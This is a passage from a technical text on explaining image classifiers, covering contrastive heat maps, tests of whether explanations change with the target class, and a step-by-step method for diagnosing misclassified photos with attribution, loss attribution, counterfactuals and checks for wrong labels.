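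A foil can also be a set of examples. DiffCAM, proposed by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compares an image with a reference group, such as photos of another class. It computes the image's values in the network's last feature layer, z, and the reference group's average, μ, and gives the feature maps the weights

w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

where S measures how much the features vary within the reference group. A feature gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in a way that is unusual for the group's members. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, as in Grad-CAM, but no class score enters the calculation.

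Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language exam that students pass or fail based on their reading and writing scores. Suppose a classifier is more sensitive to writing, and a student fails with a good writing score but a poor reading score. A gradient method would identify writing as the main factor, because a small change in it affects the prediction most. DiffCAM would identify reading, because that is where this student differs from those who passed.

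The reference group can also come from the image's own class. For handwritten zeros that a network misread, mostly as sixes, Li and colleagues used the training zeros as the reference. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and extra curves or dots. These are plausible reasons for the errors, but DiffCAM cannot confirm them, because it measures how an image differs from the reference group, not how that difference affected the scores. For a duck photographed at dusk, the map might highlight the dark sky because most duck photos lack one, even if the last layer gave darkness the same weight for every class. Testing whether a highlighted part caused an error requires changing that part and running the classifier again.

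For the same reason, some of DiffCAM's good results do not show that it explains the classifier. One test measured how precisely it located the annotated body parts that distinguish pairs of bird species. For similar species, its precision was 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the next best method. But the annotations describe how the birds differ, and the network may use other features to distinguish them.

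### Getting shared evidence back

A feature gets a contrast of zero if it raises both logits equally or if the classifier ignores it. The bill raises the duck and goose logits by 2 each, so its contrast is zero, and someone who saw only the contrast might conclude that the classifier doesn't look at bills.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, address this by reporting the two halves of the subtraction. Their method explains the difference between two logits in terms of concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from a network's internal activations. It finds ten concepts for each class and uses integrated gradients, starting from an image with no concepts present, to divide the difference among them. Each concept's value is the sum of its effect on the explained class's logit and its effect on the foil's logit with the sign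 reversed. For the duck against the goose, the same split would look like this:

| | Effect on duck | Effect on goose, reversed | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Grass | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Green head | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

In a network trained on ImageNet, one concept that counted towards "beagle" strongly favoured "English foxhound" when the two classes were compared. The network often confuses these breeds. Another concept was among the more important ones for "beagle" in general but did little to separate the two. The split showed that several important concepts raised both logits, so much of their effect cancelled. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more concepts clearly favoured "beagle". Visser and colleagues suggest that the shortage of distinguishing concepts may help explain why the network confuses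 beagles and foxhounds.

They checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts from the network's activations. This changed the difference between the two logits more than removing random concepts did. The change was also larger than when they removed the concepts most important to the explained class alone, especially for concepts that favoured the foil. They caution against relying on the exact values, because ten concepts reproduce the activations only approximately.

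For similar breeds, removing the top two concepts also changed how strongly the network favoured dogs in general over everything else. The concepts that best separated beagles from foxhounds were therefore not specific to that distinction.

Unlike the contrast, the two halves are attributions of raw logits, so they can change even when the contrast doesn't. Lowering the bill's weight by 2 for every class would leave its contrast at zero but change its halves from +2 and −2 to 0 and 0, and the table would no longer show the shared evidence.

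Comparing "duck or goose" with "gull" shows the evidence that duck and goose share, without this ambiguity. The log-odds of the pair are those of gull with the sign reversed, so the bill adds exactly 1 to them, even if the same constant is added to all three logits. CWOX compares groups in this way before it compares the classes within them. In the duck photo, the comparison with gull shows that the bill helped narrow the choice to duck and goose, and the comparison within the pair shows that the grass determined which of the two the classifier chose.

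## Whether the explanation changes when the class changes

Comparisons like these only work if the explanations of two classes differ whenever the classifier uses different evidence for them. Class sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when only the target class changes. It is close to zero for several well-known kinds of heat map.

### Measuring class sensitivity

The simplest measurement compares the maps for two classes on the same image. Researchers have used the share of top-ranked pixels the maps have in common, the correlation or distance between them, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Another approach arranges photos of known objects in a grid and checks whether the map for each class highlights the right photo.

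The duck example shows how much the result depends on the measure and the target. The bill has the largest attribution for all three logits, so the top-ranked features overlap completely. The correlation between the logit attributions is 0.69 for duck and goose and exactly 1 for duck and gull. The Shapley values of the duck and goose probabilities have a correlation of −0.98, but a plot of the absolute values would show grass as the top feature for both classes, although grass counts against one and towards the other. All of these attributions are correct, so similar maps don't always mean that a method has failed.

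Very different maps for different classes don't prove that a method works. A method that drew a new random map for every class would look extremely class-sensitive. If each map marked 5% of the pixels, only about 5% of the pixels marked in one map would also be marked in another.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models they can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One of her arguments is that the heat map explaining why an image might show a Siberian husky can be essentially the same as the one explaining why the same image might show a transverse flute. She says this happens because such maps tend to highlight the image's edges, which are the same for every class.

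If the map stays the same when the class changes, a map of the predicted class proves little about why the classifier chose that class. Someone who sees the dog highlighted under the heading "husky" may conclude that the classifier recognised the dog for good reasons. But if the map for "flute" highlights the dog too, the "husky" map only shows where the dog is. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, stating that heat maps often give essentially the same explanation for every possible prediction.

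Rudin illustrates the problem with an example, which cannot show how common the problem is. Later experiments found that the problem depends heavily on the explanation method, and mathematical analysis has explained some of the worst cases.

### Methods that redraw the image

Guided backpropagation and an older method, DeconvNet, produce much sharper pictures than plain gradients. Both change how a signal travels backwards through a ReLU, a common network component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A plain gradient stops at every ReLU whose input was negative. DeconvNet instead stops every backward signal that is itself negative, and guided backpropagation stops the signal in either case.

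Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that these methods largely redraw the input. They started with a small network with random weights. Each of its filters w_i responds to small patches of the image, and a weight V_ik connects the filter's response to the logit of class k. For a single patch y, guided backpropagation computes, up to scaling,

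Σ_i max(V_ik, 0) × w_i × 1[w_i · y > 0]

where the last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if it doesn't. On average, the random filters that respond to a patch point in the direction of the patch itself, so adding up many of them with positive weights reproduces it. The class enters only through V_ik. Setting the negative weights to zero leaves weights with a positive average, and this average is the same for every class. In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights cancel on average, so the patch does not reappear.

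Small filters make it easy to reproduce the image. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to reproduce colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels with an error below 0.1. When every hidden neuron was connected to the whole image, even 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

In a trained network the picture is only partial, because the first filters respond mostly to edges and areas without edges drop out. The result resembles a clean drawing of the object. This filtering hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues used VGG-16 to compare the maps for two randomly chosen logits on 10,000 ImageNet photos. The average distance between them was much larger for plain gradients than for the other two methods.

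They also altered a photo of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same. Those two methods therefore could not help explain why the network misclassified the altered photo.

### Methods that average the class away

A different mechanism affects some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Under one popular rule, each neuron passes its relevance down only to the neurons that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions. Each lower neuron therefore receives a weighted sum with no negative weights, and repeating this over many layers makes the explanations for different classes more alike.

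Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. An explanation of the first class starts with relevances of (1, 0), which become (0.6, 0.4) after one layer and (0.52, 0.48) after two. An explanation of the second class starts with (0, 1) and becomes (0.4, 0.6) and then (0.48, 0.52). After five layers, both are (0.500, 0.500) to three decimal places.

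*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves a general version of this. Each layer corresponds to a matrix without negative entries, and under certain conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which can be written as cγᵀ. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives (γᵀv)c, a multiple of the same vector c. The choice of class then affects only the scale of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes this difference.

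In one of their examples, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photo containing both animals were practically identical. They also compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet photos. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the affected methods, which included the LRP rule described above, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. The basic LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions and amounts to input times gradient in many networks, did not have the problem. Readers therefore need to know which LRP rule produced a heat map to tell whether it depends on the class.

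DeepLIFT also passed, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, its maps converged too. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) presents a theory covering both LRP and guided backpropagation under milder assumptions, without requiring non-negative matrices.

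Subtracting one class's map from another's is only a partial remedy. If two maps are almost identical, their difference is small and may retain little detail about the classes. Contrastive LRP separated zebras from elephants, so some information can survive, but Sixt and colleagues found that the underlying convergence remained. They suggest that researchers overlooked the problem partly because the usual test images contain only one kind of object, so a map that only outlines the object looks like a good explanation of the predicted class.

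### Grids of known objects

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used images in which the attribution should move when the class changes. They put four photos of different classes into a 2-by-2 grid, using only photos the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score, taken from an earlier test called the grid pointing game, is the share of a class's positive attribution that falls on that class's photo. A method that drew the same map for all four classes would average exactly 25%.

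Rao and colleagues found that gradients, guided backpropagation, input times gradient and integrated gradients all did poorly when used to explain the networks VGG11 and ResNet18 down to the pixels. Positive values were almost as common outside the correct photo as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM normally works, integrated gradients and input times gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM. Some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage thus comes from explaining only the last part of the network.

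The noisy pixel maps still contained information about the class. Blurring the integrated-gradients maps, so that neighbouring positive and negative values cancelled, greatly improved their scores on both networks. On VGG11, a wide enough blur raised their scores above Grad-CAM's.

The model itself can also cause a low score in this test. One grid contained two breeds of dog in opposite corners. Occlusion, which hides parts of an image and measures how the logit changes, credited both dogs for the logit of one breed. In this network every photo in the grid can affect every logit, so the other dog may actually have raised it.

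To remove this doubt, Rao and colleagues built a version called DiFull, in which each photo has its own classification head and cannot influence the others' scores. Any attribution outside the correct photo is then certainly wrong. They also put photos of the same class in opposite corners. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so it highlighted both photos, even though only one could affect the score. The gradient methods were almost perfect, since a pixel that cannot affect a score has a gradient of zero.

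Guided backpropagation also passed DiFull. The test detects attributions to pixels that had no effect, but a method can pass it without distinguishing two classes that use the same pixels. This can happen with a misclassified duck, because both candidate labels are for the same bird.

### Comparing the top two classes

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) computed a map for each of a classifier's top two classes on the same photo and measured how many of the top 5% of pixels the maps shared. They then tested statistically whether the median overlap was below 50%. Their experiments covered four convolutional networks and two image collections, with up to 1,000 photos for each combination. They kept only photos the network had classified correctly.

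The table gives the p-values for ImageNet. A value below 0.05 is good evidence that the maps typically shared less than half of their top pixels, while a value near 1 means they typically shared more than half.

| | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
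| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and that result depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues used DenseNet's last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where about 1,050 are active, Grad-CAM and three of its relatives failed with p-values of 1. Only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. The network and its predictions were the same in both cases, so a single test of Grad-CAM on DenseNet would be weak evidence about either the method or the network.

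CASE, the method they propose, changes Grad-CAM's gradients before building the map. It averages the logit gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the explained class, and calls this average γ̄. It then removes from the explained class's gradient γ the part that points in the same direction:

γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄

If goose were the only confused class in the duck example, the duck's attributions would change from 2 to 0.48 for the bill and from 0.5 to −0.64 for the grass, and stay at 0.5 for the green head. The grass would correctly count against the duck in a comparison with the goose, but the bill would still get 0.48 even though it does not distinguish the two birds. Adding 10 to the bill's weight for every class would lower its attribution to 0.12 without changing any probability. Unlike the weighted contrast, CASE can therefore give different attributions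 for the same probabilities.

CASE also does well in the overlap test partly by design, because it removes what similar classes have in common. Williamson and colleagues therefore checked whether hiding the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence. On three of the networks, no other method was significantly better than CASE. On VGG, hiding CASE's pixels lowered confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. The researchers suggest that regions shared by several classes can matter more to the network's confidence than the regions that distinguish them.

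These results support a weaker form of Rudin's objection. The maps that a widely used method produces for the two leading classes often overlap by more than half. But the leading classes for a photo are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and their maps should then overlap somewhat. The test doesn't measure the overlap for classes as different as husky and flute.

### The effect of the training loss

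The training method can also change how well a classifier's maps separate the classes. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained image networks and trained only a new classification layer on top, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and turns each logit z_c into its own probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c)), so the probabilities need not add up to one.

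With binary cross-entropy, the maps fell more consistently on the object of the explained class. This held for several attribution methods and for networks pretrained on labelled images, unlabelled images, or images paired with text. The two classifiers in each comparison differed only in the last layer, which held less than 10% of the parameters.

Gairola and colleagues attribute the difference to shift invariance. Adding 1 to all the duck photo's logits leaves its cross-entropy loss at 1.02 but increases its binary cross-entropy from 4.89 to 6.66. Training with binary cross-entropy therefore discourages evidence that raises every logit. To show how much this shared evidence can affect explanations, they built two final layers that give identical softmax probabilities for every image. In a grid test, LRP placed 65.7% of the positive relevance for "bighorn" on the correct photo with one layer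 and 11.9% with the other.

That gap comes only from explaining a raw logit, and subtracting a competing class's logit would remove it. Retraining with binary cross-entropy instead creates a new classifier that may make other mistakes, so its clearer maps cannot explain why the old classifier labeled a particular duck a goose.

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) add a second classification head to the existing classifier. The original head still makes the prediction, while the new one, trained with a form of binary cross-entropy, is used only for the heat maps. They multiplied each image by its heat map and measured how much of the predicted class's score was lost on average. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the new head reduced this loss from 46% to 19% for bird species and from 30% to 4% for car models. The results on VGG-16 were mixed. For cars, the loss fell from 56% to 10% with Grad-CAM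 but rose from 31% to 44% with its forerunner, class activation mapping (CAM).

This measure does not test class sensitivity, because it covers only the predicted class and a map that kept the whole image would get a perfect score for every class. The second head also did not make the prediction its maps are supposed to explain. On a misclassified photo, the head might favour the true class, and its map would then explain a decision the classifier never made.

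### When similar maps are correct

Some photos contain separate evidence for two classes, and a good method should find the evidence for each. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle. A vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The paper's method, SEAMS, looks for a small set of pixels that keeps a class's probability close to its original value when a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the photo replaces the other pixels.

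The mask for "ice cream" fell on the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" fell on the brown drizzle at the top. Each used less than 2% of the available pixels. SEAMS applies new random distortions at every step of its search, so two masks for the same class also differ somewhat. In a separate test with the same network, repeated masks for one class had an average overlap of 0.62 (shared area divided by combined area). That variation probably doesn't explain why the two masks fell on different foods. This is a single, well-chosen photo, but it shows that a classifier can have distinct evidence for two leading classes and that a method can separate that evidence. If another method gave identical maps for the two classes with this photo and network, the method would probably be at fault.

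For two similar birds, however, the heat map may not change. Suppose a classifier recognises two species by the head, and the only difference is that one has a red crown and the other an orange one. In a photo of a bird with a reddish crown, the round shape of the head might add 2 to both logits, while the crown adds 1.2 to one and 0.3 to the other. Because all the evidence for both species is on the head, the two heat maps would be identical after rescaling, and both would be correct. A heat map shows where the evidence is, so it cannot show that the colour of the crown made the difference. A contrast between the species would also highlight the head, with a positive sign for one and a negative sign for the other.

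Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *CAPE*, using a photo of a Siberian husky. Ordinary class activation maps highlighted similar regions for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute". CAPE replaces the classifier's output layer with one that gives every region of the image a share of each class's probability, so that the shares add up to the prediction. It could therefore divide the 1.9-percentage-point difference between the two breeds' probabilities among the regions. Its maps focused on what distinguishes the breeds and left out much of what they share, such as the torso. This helped separate the classes but lowered CAPE's scores on standard benchmarks that keep only the highlighted parts of an image, so Chowdhury and colleagues added a second version that restores the shared regions.

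Changing the image and measuring both scores can show whether similar maps are correct. Removing the bill from the duck photo lowers the duck and goose logits by 2 each, so the bill belongs in both maps. Removing the grass lowers the duck logit by 0.5 and the goose logit by 1.5, so a method that gave the grass the same value for both classes would be wrong. Low class sensitivity comes from the model if the two scores respond alike to such changes, and from the method if they respond differently but the maps don't show it.

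An easier first check is to explain the logit of a class unrelated to the photo. In the duck example, "teapot" had a weight of zero for every feature, so its map should be blank. If it shows a bird instead, either the method is redrawing the image or the logits contain a lot of evidence common to all classes. Subtracting another class's map would remove the common evidence, but would leave little of use if the method had only redrawn the image.

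## Reading a misclassified example

With a method that responds to the choice of class, explanations of the wrong and the right class can help to find out why a classifier got an example wrong. The diagnosis takes four steps:

1. Explain the predicted class.
2. Explain the true class, using the same method, baseline and settings.
3. Subtract one explanation from the other.
4. Remove or change the feature that accounts for most of the difference, and run the classifier again.

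Log-probabilities are a convenient target for the first two steps because subtracting one class's log-probability from another's gives the difference between their logits. The table shows the Shapley values for the duck photo, starting from the baseline with none of the three features.

| | Goose | Duck | Goose minus duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | +0.153 | +0.153 | 0 |
| Grass | +0.602 | −0.398 | +1 |
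| Green head | −0.180 | +0.320 | −0.5 |
| **Sum** | **+0.575** | **+0.075** | **+0.5** |

The grass is the main evidence for "goose" and the only evidence against "duck". It gives "goose" a lead of 1, which the green head reduces to 0.5. The bill favors neither class over the other.

Running the classifier again confirms this. Without the grass, it chooses duck with a probability of 0.547, against 0.331 for goose. Without the bill, it still chooses goose, with a probability of 0.547 against 0.331 for duck (the matching numbers are a coincidence).

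In a deep network, unlike a linear model, the fourth step can contradict the third, because an attribution only approximates the effect of removing a feature. Removal can also mislead, because a grey patch where the grass used to be is an unusual input, and the classifier may react to the patch. It helps to try several replacements, such as blur, a plain colour and a different background, and to hide a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image for comparison.

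### Explaining the loss

The loss for an example of true class c is L = −log p_c, so any method that is linear in its target gives feature i the attribution

A_i(L) = −A_i(log p_c)

Explaining the loss is therefore the same as explaining the true class's log-probability with the sign reversed. For the duck photo, the grass adds 0.398 to the loss, while the green head removes 0.320 and the bill 0.153. Together, the three features lower the loss from 1.099 at the baseline to 1.024. Deleting the grass lowers it further, to 0.604. This drop of 0.420 is slightly larger than the grass's Shapley value of 0.398 because a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could appear.

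This is useful with many examples, though for a single photo it adds no information beyond the duck column. A positive value always means that a feature made the prediction worse, whatever the true class was, so someone can average a feature's values over thousands of examples from different classes.

In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used such averages to look for faults in a model, built from many decision trees, that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They simulated a deployment by training the model on older hospital records and running it on later ones, and partway through they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but it was clear in the part of the loss attributed to the room.

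The same analysis revealed two problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. For a while, the field recording general anaesthesia contained faulty data. The loss due to atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, also gradually rose, which suggests that its relationship with the length of procedures was changing.

The model predicted a number of minutes rather than a class, so its loss was the squared error instead of a log-probability, but the principle is the same. An attribution of the predicted duration might well not have revealed the swapped rooms, because the model still used the room label as before. Only a comparison with the actual durations could show that the label had become misleading. Loss attribution therefore works only where the right answers are known.

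### What a diagnosis can find

A diagnosis can return at least five findings, and the explanations look different for each.

| Finding | Predicted class | True class | Difference | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading evidence | Support from something irrelevant, such as the background | Support from the object, but too little | Irrelevant feature favours the predicted class | Without that feature, the true class wins |
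| Ignored evidence | No effect from a feature that people would use | No support from that feature either | About zero for that feature | Removing the feature changes nothing |
| Shared evidence | Support from the same features as the true class | Support from the same features as the predicted class | Large values cancel, and a small remainder decides | Both scores fall together |
| Ambiguous image | Support from one object | Support from another object | Each object favours its own class | Hiding one object leaves the other's class ahead |
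| Wrong label | Support from the object itself | Little support, or support from unrelated parts | The object favours the predicted class | The labelled class wins only if the object disappears, if at all |

One example can fit several rows. The duck photo has misleading evidence (the grass), shared evidence (the bill), and arguably underused evidence (the green head). If the green head had a weight of 1.2 for "duck" instead of 0.5, the duck logit would be 3.7 and the classifier would choose "duck" despite the grass. We can't tell from the attributions whether the classifier relies too much on grass or too little on green heads, because lowering the grass's weight or raising the green head's would correct this prediction.

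The numbers alone don't distinguish misleading evidence from a wrong label, because in both cases some feature favours the predicted class over the labelled one. If the classifier predicted "goose", for example, someone has to look at the photo to see whether that feature is a lawn, which would be misleading evidence, or a goose's long neck, which would mean the label is wrong.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes four types of error that earlier reviewers had identified, and these overlap with the findings above. Confusion between two very similar classes corresponds to shared evidence. A spurious correlation, where something that often accompanies a class leads the model to predict that class, corresponds to misleading evidence. A model that fails to recognise an unusual example of a class may be ignoring evidence. In the fourth type, the object belongs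 to none of the available classes and the model assigns it to a similar one. There is then no true class to explain, so the second step of the procedure can only explain a wrong label.

### Volcanoes, syringes and airliners

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues applied the first two steps to photos that VGG-16 had misclassified, using Guided Grad-CAM to map the evidence for both the predicted and the true class. The network had classified one photo as "sandbar" when its true class was "volcano". The sandbar map highlighted the foreground and the volcano map highlighted the volcano, so the image looks ambiguous. Another prediction, "syringes", was hard to understand until its map showed which part of the photo supported it. The researchers attributed the errors partly to ambiguity in ImageNet's classes.

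The analysis covers only four photos and omits the removal step, so its explanations of the errors are plausible but untested. The fine detail in the maps comes from guided backpropagation, which mostly reproduces the photo whatever the class. Only the coarser Grad-CAM part differs much between the explanations for "volcano" and "sandbar".

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photo of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to such attacks. But the result also means that a good map of the true class may reveal little about an error, because the map of a class that narrowly lost can look like the map of one with almost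 no probability.

They also proposed a map of evidence against a class, which reverses the signs of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would raise the class's score. With the duck logit as the target, this map would be blank, because none of the three features lowers that logit. The grass would appear only if the target were the duck's log-probability or the contrast with the goose.

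### Searching for the missing evidence

In a larger and more recent test, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (*PhaseWin*, 2026) collected 2,000 misclassified ImageNet photos for each of three classifiers. They explained every photo twice, once with the wrong class as the target and once with the true class.

The method cuts a photo into 50 patches and looks for an order of revealing them that raises the target's probability as early as possible. A patch scores well if revealing it raises the probability and hiding it lowers the probability. The usual greedy search rescores every remaining patch after each choice. PhaseWin scores them all once, picks the best, drops or postpones those that score far lower, and rescores only a small group of promising ones before the next full round. On the misclassified photos, PhaseWin needed about 1,000 runs of the classifier per explanation, while the greedy search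 needed about 1,750.

The table gives PhaseWin's results. The insertion score is the target's average probability as the patches appear, and the peak is the highest probability it reaches, averaged over the photos. Two of the classifiers are versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

| | Insertion, wrong class | Insertion, true class | Peak, wrong class | Peak, true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
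| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.642 | 0.429 | 0.877 | 0.699 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.426 | 0.219 | 0.718 | 0.427 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.631 | 0.387 | 0.848 | 0.610 |

The true class was harder to explain for all three classifiers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues point out that the model did not select this class, so the model responds to it more weakly and the method has to recover evidence that the model did not use enough. Part of the gap arises simply because the insertion score is an average of probabilities, and the true class of a misclassified photo starts with a lower probability than the predicted class. A better sign of difficulty is that PhaseWin kept 93% of the greedy search's insertion score for the wrong class but only 87% for the true one.

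The peaks are more informative for diagnosis. However the patches are ordered, the last step shows the whole photo, so a method's average peak is at least as high as the true class's average probability on whole photos. One of the gradient methods had an average peak of only 0.317 on CLIP ViT-L/14, so the true class averaged at most 0.317 on whole photos. It averaged 0.699 when only a well-chosen part of each photo was shown. In many of these errors, then, the classifier could respond to evidence for the right class, but something else in the photo outweighed that evidence or drew probability away from the class.

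A search that tries about a thousand partial photos will also find some that raise a class's probability by chance. Running the same search for a third, unrelated class would show how much of the increase comes from the search itself. The comparison with other methods also favours PhaseWin, because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the insertion score measures. For the true class on CLIP ViT-L/14, PhaseWin scored 0.429, against 0.199 for RISE, a method based on random masks.

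### A jay in the wetlands

With a heat map, the viewer has to name the evidence. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) proposes FaithTrace, a method that describes the evidence in words. Two language models, one of which is also given the photo, generate 130 phrases that might describe evidence for the predicted class. FaithTrace uses CLIP to translate each phrase into a direction in the classifier's internal features, roughly the direction that makes the photo match the phrase better. It then calculates how fast the class's logit rises in that direction and returns the phrases with the steepest rise.

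In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Two earlier methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which could describe almost any bird photo, and moving the features in those directions slightly lowered the heron logit. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", which had a clearly positive effect on that logit. Most training photos of little blue herons show them in wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background caused the mistake, which would make it misleading evidence, like the grass behind the duck.

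The wetland background is a good hypothesis for the error, but it still needs the fourth step. FaithTrace measures what would happen if the photo looked more like a wetland, not how much the wetland in this photo contributed. In a network whose last layer is linear, the gradient of the heron logit with respect to that layer's inputs is the same for every photo. The ranking of phrases may therefore reflect herons in general as much as this jay. Replacing the background and running the classifier again would show how much the wetland contributed to this prediction.

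Yamauchi and colleagues also tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified photos for each of five networks. On ResNet-50, its top three phrases had an average effect of 0.069 on the predicted class's logit, compared with 0.035 for the next best method. FaithTrace selects phrases by this effect, so it was almost certain to score highest. A second test took larger steps and measured the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival instead of its logit. FaithTrace scored highest there too, which is better evidence that its phrases matter for the choice between classes.

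### Changing the image until the class changes

A counterfactual image is the input altered in a way that would have changed the classifier's answer. Attributions divide credit among the features present in the input, while a counterfactual can also add missing ones. If a classifier reads a handwritten 4 as a 9, the counterfactual might be the same digit with a wider gap at the top.

In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) created such images without knowing the true class. They argue that comparing attributions across many classes is laborious and leaves room for the interpreter's bias. Instead, they trained a second, small network, the prober, to predict from the classifier's internal features whether the classifier's answer was right. A generative model encoded the image, and they adjusted the code step by step to raise the prober's estimate that the classifier was right.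 Decoding the adjusted code gave a new image without the features that had hindered correct classification.

The prober ranked a correctly classified handwritten digit above a misclassified one about 98% of the time, compared with 84% to 86% for images in three other collections. Joung and colleagues made counterfactuals only for the digits. They also found that the prober mostly detects uncertainty, which limits what its counterfactuals can show. Making the classifier more certain could turn an unclear 4 into either a clear 4 or a clear 9. When the true class is known, raising its probability directly avoids this problem.

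Counterfactuals are rarely unique. Removing the grass makes the duck win with 0.547, but keeping the grass and adding the short neck from an earlier example also makes it win, with 0.574. The short neck was never in the photo, though, so its absence is a strange explanation of what misled the classifier.

### When the label is the mistake

Every step so far assumes that the label is correct, which is risky in popular image collections. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation photos in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the photos needed more than one label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar figure for 625 of the classes, where about 5% of photos had no correct label.

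Estimates of how many photos need several labels depend on how the annotators work. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier effort in which only about 15% of photos needed several labels and another 6% were left unlabelled as ambiguous.

Wrong labels are much more common among a classifier's apparent errors than among all photos, and their share of those errors grows as the classifier improves. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong and that the classifier's predictions differ from all of those. If it also misclassifies 10% of the correctly labelled photos, about a third of its apparent errors are label errors. If it misclassifies only 2% of them, the share is 72%.

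Reviews of actual errors fit this pattern. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), raters looked at predictions that disagreed with the labels and judged whether each was a clear mistake, not a mistake, or impossible to decide. More accurate models made fewer clear mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed every remaining error of two leading models. According to the summary in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, they examined 676 apparent mistakes, and in 298 (44%) the prediction was correct, the case was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

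Wrong labels are more common among test images chosen because models fail on them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, one such set, have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for the annotator's own errors.

Photos with several objects cause a milder version of the same problem. One of the studies summarised in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* found that models were ten percentage points less accurate on photos with several valid labels than on photos with one. The difference disappeared when any valid label counted as correct, because the models were naming an object that was in the photo but wasn't the one on the label.

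When the label is wrong, loss attribution marks evidence for the true class as harmful. If a photo of a goose were labelled "duck", the goose's long neck would get a large positive value, meaning that it made the prediction worse. When the most harmful features belong to the main object, it makes sense to check the label before blaming the model.

### From one error to a confused pair

A single diagnosis may describe a quirk of one photo, so finding out why a classifier keeps confusing two classes requires combining the diagnoses of many examples. The usual starting point is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the classifier predicted each class for examples of each true class. If the count of duck photos classified as "goose" is large, that pair is worth examining.

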